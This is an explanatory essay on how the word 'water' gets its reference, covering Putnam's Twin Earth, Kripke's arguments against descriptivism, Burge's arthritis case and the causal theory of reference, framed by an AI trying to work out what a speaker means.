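# How a word like "water" gets its reference, and whether an AI can learn what a speaker means by it

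## What is the question about Bob's "water"?

Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for, which is called its referent. The referent of "Barack Obama" is a particular man, and the referent of "water" is a certain liquid. Philosophers of language care about reference because it seems to connect talk with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reference asks how a speaker manages to use Obama's name to talk about him and say true things about him. The sound of the name doesn't determine whom it refers to, so speakers must somehow establish the connection, perhaps with help from the world around them. Philosophers disagree about how they do this.

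Anyone who has to work out what somebody else is talking about faces the same problem, and so does an AI. Suppose an AI is trying to find out what Bob, an ordinary English speaker, refers to when he says "water". It can record everything Bob says and does, question him, inspect his brain in any detail, and analyse the contents of his glass, his bath and the nearest river. It still has to decide what the word refers to, and several answers fit nearly everything Bob will ever do.

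The case comes from Will Sawin's *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* (2011), a post on the discussion site LessWrong that uses it to introduce an argument about the word "should". Sawin's AI considers asking Bob whether various items are water, but Bob might mix up his words or hallucinate. So the AI gives Bob time and whatever else he needs, and accepts what he finally decides. An AI that can also examine Bob's brain and surroundings has far more evidence, so missing data is an unlikely explanation for a wrong answer.

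### Five candidates

Bob's word "water" might refer to H2O, the chemical substance. It might instead refer to watery stuff, meaning the clear, drinkable liquid that fills rivers and falls as rain, whatever its composition. On Earth these are practically the same liquid, so people don't have to choose between them in ordinary conversation. The other possible referents depend on someone's judgment: whatever Bob calls "water", whatever experts say is water, or whatever Bob would call "water" after reflection, with all the time and information he wants.

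Philosophers distinguish H2O from watery stuff using a thought experiment by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, retold in the New Statesman (2025). Twin Earth matches Earth, down to a duplicate of the reader, except that the liquid people there drink, bathe in and call "water" is not H2O but has some other composition, XYZ for short. If Bob travels to Twin Earth with a party of chemists, and two more mundane mishaps are added, the five candidates can all be told apart.

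| Situation | H2O | Watery stuff | What Bob calls "water" | What experts say is water | What Bob would call "water" after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob drinks from a river of XYZ and says "good water". The chemists tell him that it isn't water. He thinks it over and keeps the word, because he only ever cared about drinking and washing. | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The same river and the same remark, but on thinking it over Bob takes the word back, because he always meant the stuff at home. | no | yes | yes | no | no |
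| At a dim party Bob picks up a glass of gin and calls it "water". | no | no | yes | no | no |
| A faulty instrument leads every chemist to declare that a newly found lake of H2O isn't water. Bob swims in it and calls it "water", and no amount of reflection changes his mind. | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Each pair of candidates gives different answers in at least one row, but some pairs are hard to separate. H2O and the experts' word differ only when the instrument is faulty. Watery stuff and Bob's considered verdict differ only when Bob's temperament changes while the river stays the same.

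The gin example is a serious problem for the idea that "water" refers to whatever Bob calls "water". Bob himself would say he made a mistake in calling the gin "water", but on that view he can't have made one. A defender could say instead that "water" refers to what Bob calls "water" in good conditions, such as when he is sober and in daylight, but would then have to say which conditions are good. Sawin's AI offers unlimited time and resources, which in effect defines good conditions very generously.

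Experts can err, as the last row supposes, but the case for their candidate rests on a real feature of how people use words. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2013), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, point out that people often use words they only half understand, and usually intend them in the same sense as everyone else. Philosophers call this deference. The paper's example, which the philosopher Tyler Burge devised in 1979, is a patient, Bert, who tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. Burge holds that Bert has said something false, since "arthritis" covers only ailments of the joints and Bert wants to use the word as the community does. On this view, Bert is wrong by a shared standard that reflects the medical definition. This is a weaker claim than that a thing is arthritis whenever doctors say so, because a doctor can misapply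 the definition to a particular knee. Anyone who favours the experts' candidate for "water" probably wants the weaker claim, which is compatible with experts being misled by a faulty instrument.

### Reference, extension and meaning

The yes and no entries in the table concern extension, which for a general word is everything the word is true of. The extension of "water" is all the samples of water. Even a complete list of the samples in Bob's actual surroundings wouldn't settle whether his word refers to H2O or to watery stuff, because there is no XYZ around him. The AI therefore has to know what Bob's word would be true of in circumstances that have never arisen.

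"What Bob means" can also cover more than reference. In the comments on Sawin's post *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on the site, distinguished what a sentence means from what a hearer can infer from it and from what the speaker wants to get across. When Alice tells Bob that it's raining, she may want him to know about the puddles, and he may conclude that the sun isn't out, but Wei Dai insisted that the sentence means neither. An AI that logs the effects of Bob's speech needs to make the same distinctions. If Bob shouts "there's water on the stairs" and everybody slows down, the shout has worked as a warning, but "water" still doesn't refer to danger.

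### Three questions in one

The question of what Bob's "water" refers to combines three separate questions. What makes H2O, or anything else, the referent of his word? How could an AI, or anybody, discover the referent? And is discovering it enough for an AI to have Bob's concept of water?

What fixes the referent of Bob's "water" is a question for metasemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* distinguishes semantics, which says what the words and sentences of a language mean, from metasemantics, which explains which facts about a person or group give them those meanings. García-Carpintero, in *Foundational Semantics I*, draws much the same distinction with the terms "descriptive" and "foundational". For example, an entry in a dictionary of Bob's language that reads "water: H2O" would be a piece of semantics, and an explanation of why the entry is right, if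 it is, would be a piece of metasemantics.

People can agree that "water" refers to H2O and still disagree about why it does. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies to Mandelkern and Linzen, who argued in 2024 that the texts of language models (neural networks trained to predict text) plausibly refer to things. On their account, "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ among English speakers because H2O, and not XYZ, played a part in the word's history. Ostertag disputes this explanation, arguing that a word's history does not in general ground what the word refers to.

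The two broad answers to the metasemantic question are internalism, on which facts inside a person settle what that person's words and thoughts mean, and externalism, on which what those words and thoughts are about depends partly on facts outside the person. Putnam used his Twin Earth thought experiment to argue for externalism. According to the New Statesman, he concluded that a speaker on Twin Earth means something different by "water" from her duplicate on Earth, even if the two have the same psychological states, beliefs and desires.

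The philosopher David Lewis (1983) gave a less exotic example in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, using Saul Kripke's character Pierre. Pierre has heard of London under the name "Londres" and believes it to be pretty. Had he been psychologically the same but differently placed, the city he had heard of as "Londres" might have been Bristol, and he would then have believed Bristol to be pretty. Lewis partly agreed with each side. He held that the belief "in the head", which governs Pierre's behaviour, is the same in both situations, but that the ordinary report "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true only in the first.

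The five candidates don't sort neatly into the two families. An internalist can easily accept watery stuff, since a description in Bob's head might single it out. H2O suits an externalist better, because speakers used the word for centuries before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Experts are outside Bob. His verdict after reflection is harder to classify. It looks internal, but it depends on the information he has, so if the AI tells him what is in the river, his answer depends on the river. The standard by which he judges that information might still be internal.

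### Fixing the referent and finding it

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, had earlier used a case much like Bob's to distinguish what fixes a speaker's meaning from how someone could find it out. He imagines an interpreter who knows everything about Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, which chemical substances he absorbs, his whole physical history, and how all of this would have gone had things been otherwise. The interpreter has to work out from this what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise his question, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He warns that he isn't asking how anyone could find out what Karl believes, desires and means.

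Lewis assumes that two Karls who were exactly alike physically, in his very wide sense of "physical", could not differ in what they mean. If the same is true of Bob, there is no further hidden fact about him for the AI to miss. But the AI may still be unable to tell what he means by "water". Its daily records of Bob drinking H2O are also records of him drinking watery stuff, because on Earth these are the same event, so more records of the same kind will not help. The AI lacks a principle for getting from the records to the referent, and supplying one is the metasemantic task.

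Lewis later judged that he had also considered too narrow a range of facts. In the 1983 postscript he held that the right interpretation of Karl depends partly on how best to interpret others of his kind. He compared Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. One of the calculator's internal states still counts as storing a certain number because that is what the state does in other calculators of the same model, even if it doesn't do so in this one. On this view, an AI that studied only Bob, however thoroughly, might miss facts it needs to interpret him.

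Perhaps nothing fixes a single referent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts W. V. Quine's argument that reference is indeterminate in any language, so that when a speaker says "rabbit", nothing can settle which specific object she refers to. If he was right, an AI that gave several equally good answers would not have made a mistake. Lewis allowed for this outcome. He assumed that the physical facts determine what Karl means as far as anything does, and that whatever they leave open is indeterminate.

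Sawin himself uses Bob to distinguish a test for water from a definition of "water". He grants that a substance is water, in Bob's language, if and only if Bob would decide that it is, given all the time, intelligence and other resources he wants. But this can't be what "water" means to Bob, because to judge whether the stuff in his glass is water he would have to ask whether he would judge it to be water, which raises the same question again, without end. In *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, Sawin concludes that "this is water" depends only on facts about the stuff, not also on facts about Bob's head. Wei Dai made a related point in the comments with a parody. One could find the trillionth digit of pi by asking what idealised human reasoners would say it is, but "the trillionth digit of pi" doesn't mean "whatever those reasoners would say".

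The regress is a good argument against treating Bob's considered verdict as his definition, but it doesn't refute the view that facts about his considered verdicts fix the referent. Whatever fixes a word's referent need not be anything the speaker consults. If a word's history fixes its referent, for example, Bob doesn't consult that either. The problem with this view is that when Bob reflects on the river of XYZ, he presumably applies some standard, such as "same stuff as at home" or "good for drinking". If he does, the standard seems to settle the referent, and his reflection reveals that standard. Sawin's test also assumes that the extra time and intelligence don't change Bob's language. A much cleverer Bob might start using the word differently, and his verdicts would then be about a different word that is spelled the same way.

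Instead of waiting, the AI might try to work out the answer from Bob's brain. Luke Muehlhauser, whose writing on ethics had prompted Sawin's post, suggested in the comments that one sense of a sentence's "meaning" is given by a full analysis of the cognitive algorithms that produced it, which the speaker can't access. From this analysis, we would learn the conditions under which the sentence is true. Wei Dai doubted that this would always work, since nobody could find truth conditions by examining the code of a simple chatbot like ELIZA, set up to print "murder is wrong" now and then. Muehlhauser agreed that this was an open research question. Bob's brain is far more complex than ELIZA, and the analysis might succeed there, but even a complete explanation of how Bob produces an utterance is different from an explanation of what the utterance is about.

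### Having the concept

Suppose the AI correctly writes down "H2O" as what Bob's word "water" refers to. This doesn't settle whether it has Bob's concept of water. A codebreaker can establish that "Falcon" in a set of intercepted messages refers to a particular ship without ever thinking of the ship as its crew does. Bob, meanwhile, may think about water all day and be unable to give its formula. So it is possible to know what a word refers to, under some scientific description, without having its user's concept, and vice versa.

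Externalists may add a further condition. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* describes their claim that some concepts are "wide", meaning that nobody can have them without standing in the right relation to a certain kind of environment. If the concept of water is wide, an AI that has never dealt with water needs some suitable link to it, possibly through Bob, before it can share his concept, however accurate its notes are. The essay disputes Paul Boghossian's argument that one could know a concept like water to be wide just by thinking about Twin Earth, and argues that reaching this conclusion also requires empirical assumptions.

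How much this matters depends on what the AI is for. An AI that keeps Bob's supply of water clean may only need to know what his word "water" refers to, but one that has to predict what he will say beside a river of XYZ should also know how he thinks about water.

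## Why doesn't what is in Bob's head settle the answer?

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam, Saul Kripke and Tyler Burge argued that nothing in a speaker's head is enough to fix what the speaker's words refer to. Most philosophers of language came to accept this view, externalism, which *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* calls the received view in semantics. It conflicts with descriptivism, the view that a word refers to whatever fits the description its user associates with it. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, held versions of descriptivism for proper names. An AI that relied on descriptivism would ask Bob what water is, or read the answer off his brain, and get something like "the clear liquid that people drink and wash in, that fills rivers and falls as rain". It would then look for whatever fits that description.

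### The case for descriptions

In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures first published in 1972, Kripke makes the case for descriptivism before rejecting it. Any rival theory has to explain how speakers refer to things they can't point to. Bob can point to a glass of water, but not to Napoleon. If someone asks whom he means by "Napoleon", he can answer "the emperor of the French who lost at Waterloo", which fits exactly one man. Without such a description, it is hard to see what connects the name to the man.

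Descriptions also help with two old puzzles. "Hesperus" was a name for a bright body in the evening sky and "Phosphorus" for one in the morning sky, and both turned out to be the planet Venus. The first puzzle is why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" reports a discovery while "Hesperus is Hesperus" doesn't. Descriptivists can say that astronomers discovered that the thing seen in the evening is the thing seen in the morning. The second puzzle is what somebody means by asking whether Aristotle ever existed. They are probably asking whether any one Greek philosopher did the things people say Aristotle did, since they can hardly be picking out a man and asking whether he existed.

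The obvious difficulty is that people associate different descriptions with the same name. Frege noticed that one speaker may think of Aristotle as Plato's disciple and Alexander's teacher, and another as the teacher of Alexander who came from Stagira. He tolerated this looseness in ordinary language. John Searle instead developed an idea of Ludwig Wittgenstein's and tied each name to a cluster of descriptions, so that the name refers to whatever satisfies enough of them. Kripke compares this to a vote in which some properties count more than others. Under this theory, Bob can also be wrong about Aristotle in several respects and still refer to him.

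A descriptivist might claim that the cluster of descriptions a speaker associates with a name gives the name's meaning. Kripke distinguishes this from the weaker claim that the cluster only determines whom the name refers to. The weaker claim is harder to refute.

The weaker claim, applied to "water", is that Bob's word refers to whatever best fits his beliefs about the stuff, with the more important beliefs counting for more. If that is right, the AI needs only a good reading of Bob's brain and a list of the world's liquids to work out what he means.

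### Twin Earth

Putnam used Twin Earth in *Meaning and Reference* (1973), and at greater length in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), against two assumptions he found throughout earlier theories of meaning: that knowing a word's meaning is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension. The argument applies to Frege too, because although he took meanings to be abstract and public rather than mental, he still thought that grasping one was an individual psychological act.

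Putnam's argument is only about psychological states "in the narrow sense", which don't require anything to exist besides the person who is in them. Jealousy, as people ordinarily understand it, isn't narrow, because Bob can't be jealous of Alice unless Alice exists.

1. Knowing the meaning of a word is a matter of being in a certain narrow psychological state.
2. The meaning of a word determines its extension, so words with the same meaning have the same extension.
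3. Therefore two speakers in exactly the same narrow psychological state can't use a word with different extensions.
4. In 1750 Oscar, a typical English speaker on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth are in the same narrow psychological state.
5. In 1750 the extension of "water" is H2O when Oscar uses it and XYZ when his counterpart does.
6. So the assumptions in steps 1 and 2 can't both be true.

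Putnam gets to step 3 by noting that to know what "water" means, a speaker must have the right meaning in mind and also know that it is the meaning of "water". If Oscar took the word to have one meaning and his counterpart took it to have another, they would know different things and so be in different states. So if they are in the same state, the word has the same meaning for both of them, and therefore the same extension.

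Putnam chose 1750 because chemistry had not yet developed on either planet. A modern Bob who has heard the formula H2O would differ psychologically from a twin who has heard another formula, but in 1750 Oscar and his counterpart could have had the same feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Nobody around them could have told the liquids apart, and Putnam supposes that their scientists would have needed about fifty years to discover the difference.

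The argument depends most on step 5, which says that "water" already had different extensions on the two planets when nobody could tell. Putnam defends this step by considering how people explain the word. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water", assuming that its contents are the same liquid as most of what her community calls "water". If the glass turns out to contain gin, she withdraws the explanation. Otherwise she means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the sample, and it may take any amount of science to find out what is. An Earth speaker in 1750 might have called XYZ "water", but on Putnam's account this would have been a mistake, based on the false belief that XYZ was the same liquid as the contents of Lake Michigan. Speakers in 1850 knew that the two liquids were different, but they used the word with the same meaning as she did.

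### Did the word cover both liquids?

D. H. Mellor, Searle and Tim Crane have resisted this step of the argument. Perhaps "water" in 1750 was true of both H2O and XYZ on both planets. In that case Oscar was right to call XYZ "water", and he and his twin meant the same thing. Searle held that once speakers discovered water's composition, they could either redefine the word as H2O or keep using it for anything with water's familiar properties. He found the second option more plausible for Twin Earth, because otherwise many other words would have to change too. For example, ice cream there contains XYZ, but a visitor from Earth would surely still call it ice cream.

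The example isn't very convincing, since people identify ice cream by its recipe and taste, and nobody expects to discover its hidden nature. But the objection doesn't depend on it. If Oscar's word refers to watery stuff, step 5 is false and the story gives no reason to look outside his head. So anyone who uses Twin Earth to show that what is in Bob's head doesn't settle the referent has already assumed that "water" refers to H2O rather than watery stuff, at least for a speaker like Oscar. That assumption needs its own support, from chemistry and from how speakers judge such cases.

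### Are the twins really duplicates?

Another objection is that the human body contains a lot of water, so Oscar's counterpart would have XYZ in his cells and the two men couldn't be exact copies. Putnam invites readers to imagine an exact copy if they wish, but adds that his stories "will not depend on this". He needs the two men to share their psychological states, and it seems a brain full of XYZ could support the same thoughts and sensations as one full of H2O.

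Another of Putnam's examples works even if thoughts depend on the exact chemistry of the brain. In it, only an expert can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones. On Twin Earth, molybdenum is the common metal, pans are made with it, and the words "aluminium" and "molybdenum" are swapped. Two speakers who know no metallurgy could have identical bodies and be in the same state, yet differ in what "aluminium" is true of.

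### Do the twins share a word?

A recent objection is that the argument assumes Oscar and his counterpart use the same word. James Miller (2025), in *'Water' and 'Water'*, points out that nobody would be surprised if two different words had different meanings. He looks for something that would make the two utterances instances of one word. Putnam can't appeal to a shared meaning, because he concludes that the meanings differ. Having the same sound is a poor test, because Oscar would then be using a new word when his voice was croaky. A shared origin fails too, because the words developed separately on two planets, even if their histories match in every detail.

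Putnam could concede that they are different words. But then, Miller argues, the twins know different words, and which words someone knows is part of their psychology. So the twins aren't in the same psychological state, and step 4 is false.

Miller stresses that this refutes only one way of arguing for externalism, not externalism itself. But the concession seems to damage the argument less than he suggests. If the twins differ psychologically only because their words began on different planets, examining the two men alone would not reveal the difference, so it isn't a difference in narrow psychological state. Miller considers this reply and answers that Putnam would still have to explain what a word is. He may be right, but an AI that compared scans of the two brains still could not work out from them which liquid either man was talking about.

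### Which assumption should go?

If the argument works, at least one of the two assumptions is false, and Putnam discusses which to give up. Words such as "I" and "here" are indexical, which means their extension depends on who uses them and where. When Oscar and his twin each think "I have a headache", "I" refers to a different man in each thought, but nobody infers that they have different concepts of themselves. Putnam claims that "water" also has an indexical component, which had gone unnoticed, because it covers whatever is the same liquid as the water around here. One could then give up the assumption in step 2 and hold that "water" has the same meaning on both planets but a different extension.

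Putnam prefers to say that "water" has different meanings on Earth and Twin Earth. Suppose people on Twin Earth began to pronounce their word "water" as "quaxel". Changing a word's pronunciation doesn't change its meaning, so if "water" meant the same on both planets, "quaxel" would mean the same as our "water" while referring to a different liquid. Putnam found this highly counterintuitive. Whether the meanings differ matters little to Bob's case, because either way what is in his head doesn't fix the referent by itself.

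Descriptivists can also use the comparison with "I" to explain the example. Bob's description might be "the stuff that fills the rivers around here", which picks out H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Descriptivism is therefore compatible with Twin Earth, provided that what the description refers to can depend partly on where Bob is. Two-dimensional semantics develops this idea by giving "water" one kind of meaning that the twins share and another that they don't.

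### Elms and beeches

Putnam also used himself as an example. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and his concept of each was the same, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. Yet when he used the words "elm" and "beech", he still referred to elms and beeches respectively.

A defender of the older theory might say that Putnam's concepts of elms and beeches do differ, since he presumably thought of elms as the trees that people call "elms". Putnam replies with a version of Twin Earth where the words "elm" and "beech" are swapped. His molecule-for-molecule duplicate has the same verbalised thoughts, sense data and dispositions, but refers to beeches when he says "elm". Both men could offer the description "the trees that people around here call 'elms'", but it would pick out different trees.

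The elm case shows that a word's reference can also depend on other speakers. In 1750 nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart, so the difference in reference had to come from the liquids themselves. But many people can tell elms from beeches, and speakers like Putnam, who can't, rely on them. He called this the division of linguistic labour, and conjectured that every linguistic community has at least some words that work this way. Many people buy, wear or talk about gold, for example, but only a few need to be able to test for it.

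The elm case also avoids the dispute over whether a word covers both kinds of thing. It would be very odd to say that Putnam's "elm" was true of beeches as well, because then he could never have mistaken a beech for an elm, and he knew he was liable to do that.

Putnam thought "water" involved no such division of labour before chemistry, but that it does now, because few adults could tell water from a liquid that superficially resembled it. If he is right, the AI has to examine other speakers as well as the river.

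### Kripke's modal argument

Kripke argues against descriptions more directly, starting with the idea that a description gives a name's meaning. He calls a word or phrase a rigid designator if it refers to the same thing in every possible world (every way things might have gone) where that thing exists. "The President of the U.S. in 1970" refers to Richard Nixon, but it isn't rigid, because Hubert Humphrey might have been President that year. The name "Nixon" is rigid, because nobody else could have been Nixon.

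*Kripke against descriptivism* sets out the argument using a list of Aristotle's supposed features, such as having taught Alexander, having studied with Plato and having been a philosopher. If the name means "whoever has most of these features", then "if Aristotle exists, he has most of these features" is a necessary truth, one that would hold however things had gone. But it isn't a necessary truth, because Aristotle might never have gone into philosophy or teaching. He would then have done something else with his life, and anyone who had done those things in his place would not have been Aristotle. So the name doesn't mean the same as the description.

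One reply is that a description can be read as picking out whoever actually fits it, even when we are discussing what might have happened. "The man who taught Alexander might not have taught him" is true if it is about the man who in fact taught him, and perhaps names always work like descriptions read that way. Kripke answers with the sentence "Aristotle was fond of dogs". Whether it is true of another possible history always depends on how that same man felt about dogs, while the truth of "the last great philosopher of antiquity was fond of dogs" can depend on how someone else felt. Neither sentence contains a "might" for the description to be read outside of, so the reply doesn't explain this difference.

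Putnam applied the idea of rigidity to "water". Suppose that a speaker explains the word by pointing to a glass and saying "this is water". There are two ways to extend the explanation to other possible worlds:

- For every world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as what "this" refers to **in W**.
- For every world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as what "this" refers to **in the actual world**.

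If the glass in some possible world contains XYZ, the first rule makes XYZ water in that world, and the second does not. Putnam held that speakers intend the second rule, which makes "water" rigid. Since the actual glass contains H2O, nothing in any possible world is water unless it is H2O. "Water is H2O" is then one of the statements that Kripke counts as necessary even though people learned them by investigation. Cohen (2008), in *Kripke*, lists it beside "gold has atomic number 79". People can imagine experiments that would convince them that water isn't H2O, but Putnam concludes that this makes water not being H2O only conceivable, not possible.

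The modal argument doesn't refute the weaker claim that a description merely determines what a word refers to. Kripke gives the example of someone who fixes the length "one metre" as the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain time. If someone had heated the stick, it would have been longer than a metre, so "one metre" doesn't mean "the length of the stick, whatever that might have been". The description served only to pick out a length. Bob could likewise use "the clear liquid in these rivers" to pick out a liquid, and still mean that liquid when he imagines rivers filled with something else.

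### Ignorance and error

To refute the weaker claim, Kripke needs speakers who refer to something that their descriptions don't single out. One of his examples is the physicist Richard Feynman. A person in the street may say that Feynman is "a physicist or something", without supposing that only one man fits this description. Kripke thinks this person still uses the name to refer to Feynman. Other speakers give a description that sounds better but is circular. They say Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, and when asked what that is, they say it is Einstein's theory.

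In another example, the description fits exactly one person, but the wrong one. Many people know nothing about the logician Kurt Gödel except that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. If the description fixed the referent, people who say "Gödel" would have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke thinks they have been talking about Gödel and believing something false about him. He also gives the real example of Giuseppe Peano, whom many people know only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered the axioms first, but these people don't refer to Dedekind when they say "Peano".

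Descriptivists can instead say that "Gödel" means "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". Kripke replies that common opinion may change without a particular speaker noticing. If most people now credit Dedekind with the axioms, someone who still credits Peano would, on this proposal, refer to Dedekind by "Peano". Kripke also replies that the proposal is circular if everyone adopts it. People can't attribute a proof to Gödel unless they can already refer to him, and they can't all do that by meaning "the man to whom we attribute it".

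P. F. Strawson suggested that one speaker may borrow a reference from another. Bob may use "Gödel" to mean the man Joe has in mind, and Joe may use it to mean the man Harry has in mind. Kripke objects that Bob may not remember where he got the name, and can't be sure that Joe's description leads back to the right man. In Kripke's view, the chain of speakers through which the name actually reached Bob determines whom he refers to, whether or not he could describe that chain.

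In one sense, descriptivism can hardly fail. Robert Nozick pointed out to Kripke that any correct theory of reference that doesn't use the notion of reference would supply a description, namely "whatever meets the conditions of the theory". Kripke replied that this would have to be a completely different sort of description from those Frege, Russell and Searle had in mind. Such a description would also be of little use to the AI, because Bob almost certainly doesn't have the theory in his head.

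The arguments from ignorance and error count less against descriptivism about "water" than about "elm" or "molybdenum". Bob drinks water, pours it and washes in it every day, so he knows much more about it than most people know about Gödel. It is hard to imagine him being so ignorant or mistaken that his beliefs about water fit some other liquid on Earth better. The arguments also rely on judgments about imaginary cases, and researchers have since surveyed ordinary speakers about those cases.

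### Arthritis

This report has so far used Burge's patient, who believes he has arthritis in his thigh, as an example of deference. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) uses him to reach, in three steps, a conclusion about thought as well as language.

In the actual situation, the patient is a rational, generally competent speaker of English with many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks, correctly, that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. When his doctor tells him that he can't have arthritis in his thigh, he is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

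Burge then asks what would have happened if the patient had lived among people who used the word differently. From birth until he speaks to the doctor, the patient goes through the same physical events, has the same diseases, makes the same movements, hears the same word forms, and feels the same pains. But in this community, doctors, lexicographers and informed laypeople also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints.

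In the last step, Burge argues that this patient probably has no beliefs about arthritis. In his community the word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, he knows no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief from the actual patient's, and it may well be true. The patient's beliefs differ between the two situations even though the only other difference is how people around him use the word.

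This goes further than Putnam's argument. Putnam allowed that the twins were in the same psychological state but concluded that their words still differed in extension. In Burge's case, the beliefs differ too. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* therefore finds Putnam's slogan that "'meanings' just ain't in the head" misleading. On Burge's view, the twins' thoughts also differ, so meanings are in the head, but which meanings they are depends partly on what is outside it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* uses the name anti-individualism for the general thesis that the nature of most mental states that represent something depends on more than the individual's own body and characteristics.

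In Burge's case, the community differs between the two situations, rather than the liquid in the rivers as in the water story. The patient's body and ailments are the same in both, so the objection about water in the twins' cells doesn't arise, and neither does the question of whether a word covers two lookalike substances.

An internalist can reply that the patient has his own concept, which covers ailments of the thigh as well as the joints. His belief is then true, he would have had the same belief in the other community, and his only mistake is about which word other people use for it. McKinsey argues in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* that Burge's argument establishes much less than both internalists and externalists have claimed. But the private-concept reply fits poorly with the patient's reaction. If he had meant his own concept, he could have told the doctor that he had the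 ailment he was talking about and had only given it the wrong name. Instead, he gives up the belief. This isn't conclusive, since people sometimes accept a correction just to keep a conversation going, but it is what we would expect from someone who had meant what everyone else means.

Miller raises his question about words here too, since Burge also seems to need the patient to use the same word in both situations. Miller retells the case with a second patient on Twin Earth, where the word has a separate origin. But Burge describes one patient and two ways his community might have used the word. The word could have the same origin in both situations, with the histories diverging only later. A theory that identifies words by their origins could then count "arthritis" as the same word in both.

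If Burge is right, the AI couldn't learn what the patient believes from even a perfect scan of his brain, because the scan would be the same in both communities. The scan might still show that he is disposed to accept correction from doctors and dictionaries. That would give the AI a good reason to consult them, but it would have to look outside his brain to find their definitions.

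## How do samples, experts and chains of speakers fix a referent?

If nothing in Bob's head is enough to fix what "water" refers to, something outside it must help. Putnam and Kripke gave similar accounts of what that is, which philosophers usually call the causal theory of reference. The theory has three steps when applied to "water".

1. Someone introduces the word for certain samples, such as the liquid in a glass or a river.
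2. The word then covers everything that is the same stuff as the samples, wherever it is and whether or not anyone can recognise it.
3. Other people learn the word from those who already use it, intend to keep its reference, and pass it on in the same way.

*The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) notes that Kripke called his account of names a "picture" and denied that he had a full theory. Later philosophers treated it as a theory anyway and looked for cases that it gets wrong.

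### From samples to a kind

People have handled only a tiny share of the world's water, yet the word "water" also applies to ice-melt that nobody has seen. Step 2 explains how, provided that the samples belong to a natural kind, a class whose members share an underlying nature. Putnam's *Is Semantics Possible?* (1970) gives gold, lemons, tigers and acids as examples. In each class, deep-lying mechanisms hold together or explain the features by which people normally recognise the members.

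Putnam allowed that the samples might turn out to have no such nature in common. If the liquids people called "water" had shared nothing important except their look, taste and so on, then anything with enough of those features would have been water. Cases of some diseases turned out to share only their symptoms, while cases of tuberculosis turned out to share a cause. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have quite different compositions but much the same texture. Putnam thought that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, "water" would have been like "jade", and chemists would have reported that there were two kinds of water. So, on his account, XYZ isn't water partly because there was none of it among the samples.

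Putnam holds that a word can exclude things its users have no way of excluding. He imagines a piece of metal that passed every test for gold in Archimedes' day, but which a modern chemist can easily tell from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold, and Putnam says he would have been wrong. Saying so needn't impose our standards on him. The metal would have behaved differently from his other samples in some experiment, perhaps by separating into two metals when he melted it. If he had seen this, he would have started to doubt that it was gold, and if someone had then explained the difference in structure, he would have agreed that it wasn't.

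He might instead have answered that the metal was gold simply because it passed the tests. Putnam recognised that this was a dispute about what speakers intend. He admitted that he couldn't be certain about ancient Greek, but he had no serious doubt about present-day English. Step 2 therefore depends on a fact about speakers as well as a fact about samples. An AI could investigate what Bob intends by showing him two liquids that behave differently in some experiment and seeing whether he still cares only that both are good to drink.

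### What experts contribute

Putnam's account also involves other speakers. People who can't recognise gold rely on people who can, which he called the division of linguistic labour. He compared words to tools. One person can use a hammer, but a steamship needs a crew, and he thought philosophers had treated words too much like hammers. The linguistic division of labour depends on an ordinary one. If only people who could test for gold had any reason to talk about it, everyone who had the word would also know how to test for it. Some words, such as "chair", don't need experts.

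For water, the experts are chemists. They check whether a liquid is the same stuff as the samples, and they can all be wrong about it, as in the case of the faulty instrument. In 1750 there were no such experts. Putnam remarks in passing that one could treat the division of labour as extending across time, so that speakers in 1750 relied on chemists who hadn't been born yet, but he doesn't develop the idea.

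Putnam says that to acquire a word, an ordinary speaker must still know its stereotype, a conventional idea of what a normal member of the kind is like. If a man points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, there is little point in discussing tigers with him. How much a speaker must know depends on the community. English speakers must know that tigers have stripes, but they needn't be able to tell an elm from a beech. Putnam imagines a tribe that expects everyone to know the difference between the two trees.

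A speaker can have a wrong stereotype of a substance and still refer to it. Putnam's example is gold, which he says people think of as yellow although the pure metal is nearly white. Pure gold is in fact yellow, but his mistake also supports the point, because he was clearly still talking about gold when he got its colour wrong.

Putnam proposed to describe a word's meaning by listing at least four components. His entry for "water" is, in part:

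| Component | Entry for "water" |
|---|---|
| Syntactic markers | mass noun, concrete |
| Semantic markers | natural kind, liquid |
| Stereotype | colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching, etc. |
| Extension | H2O, give or take impurities |

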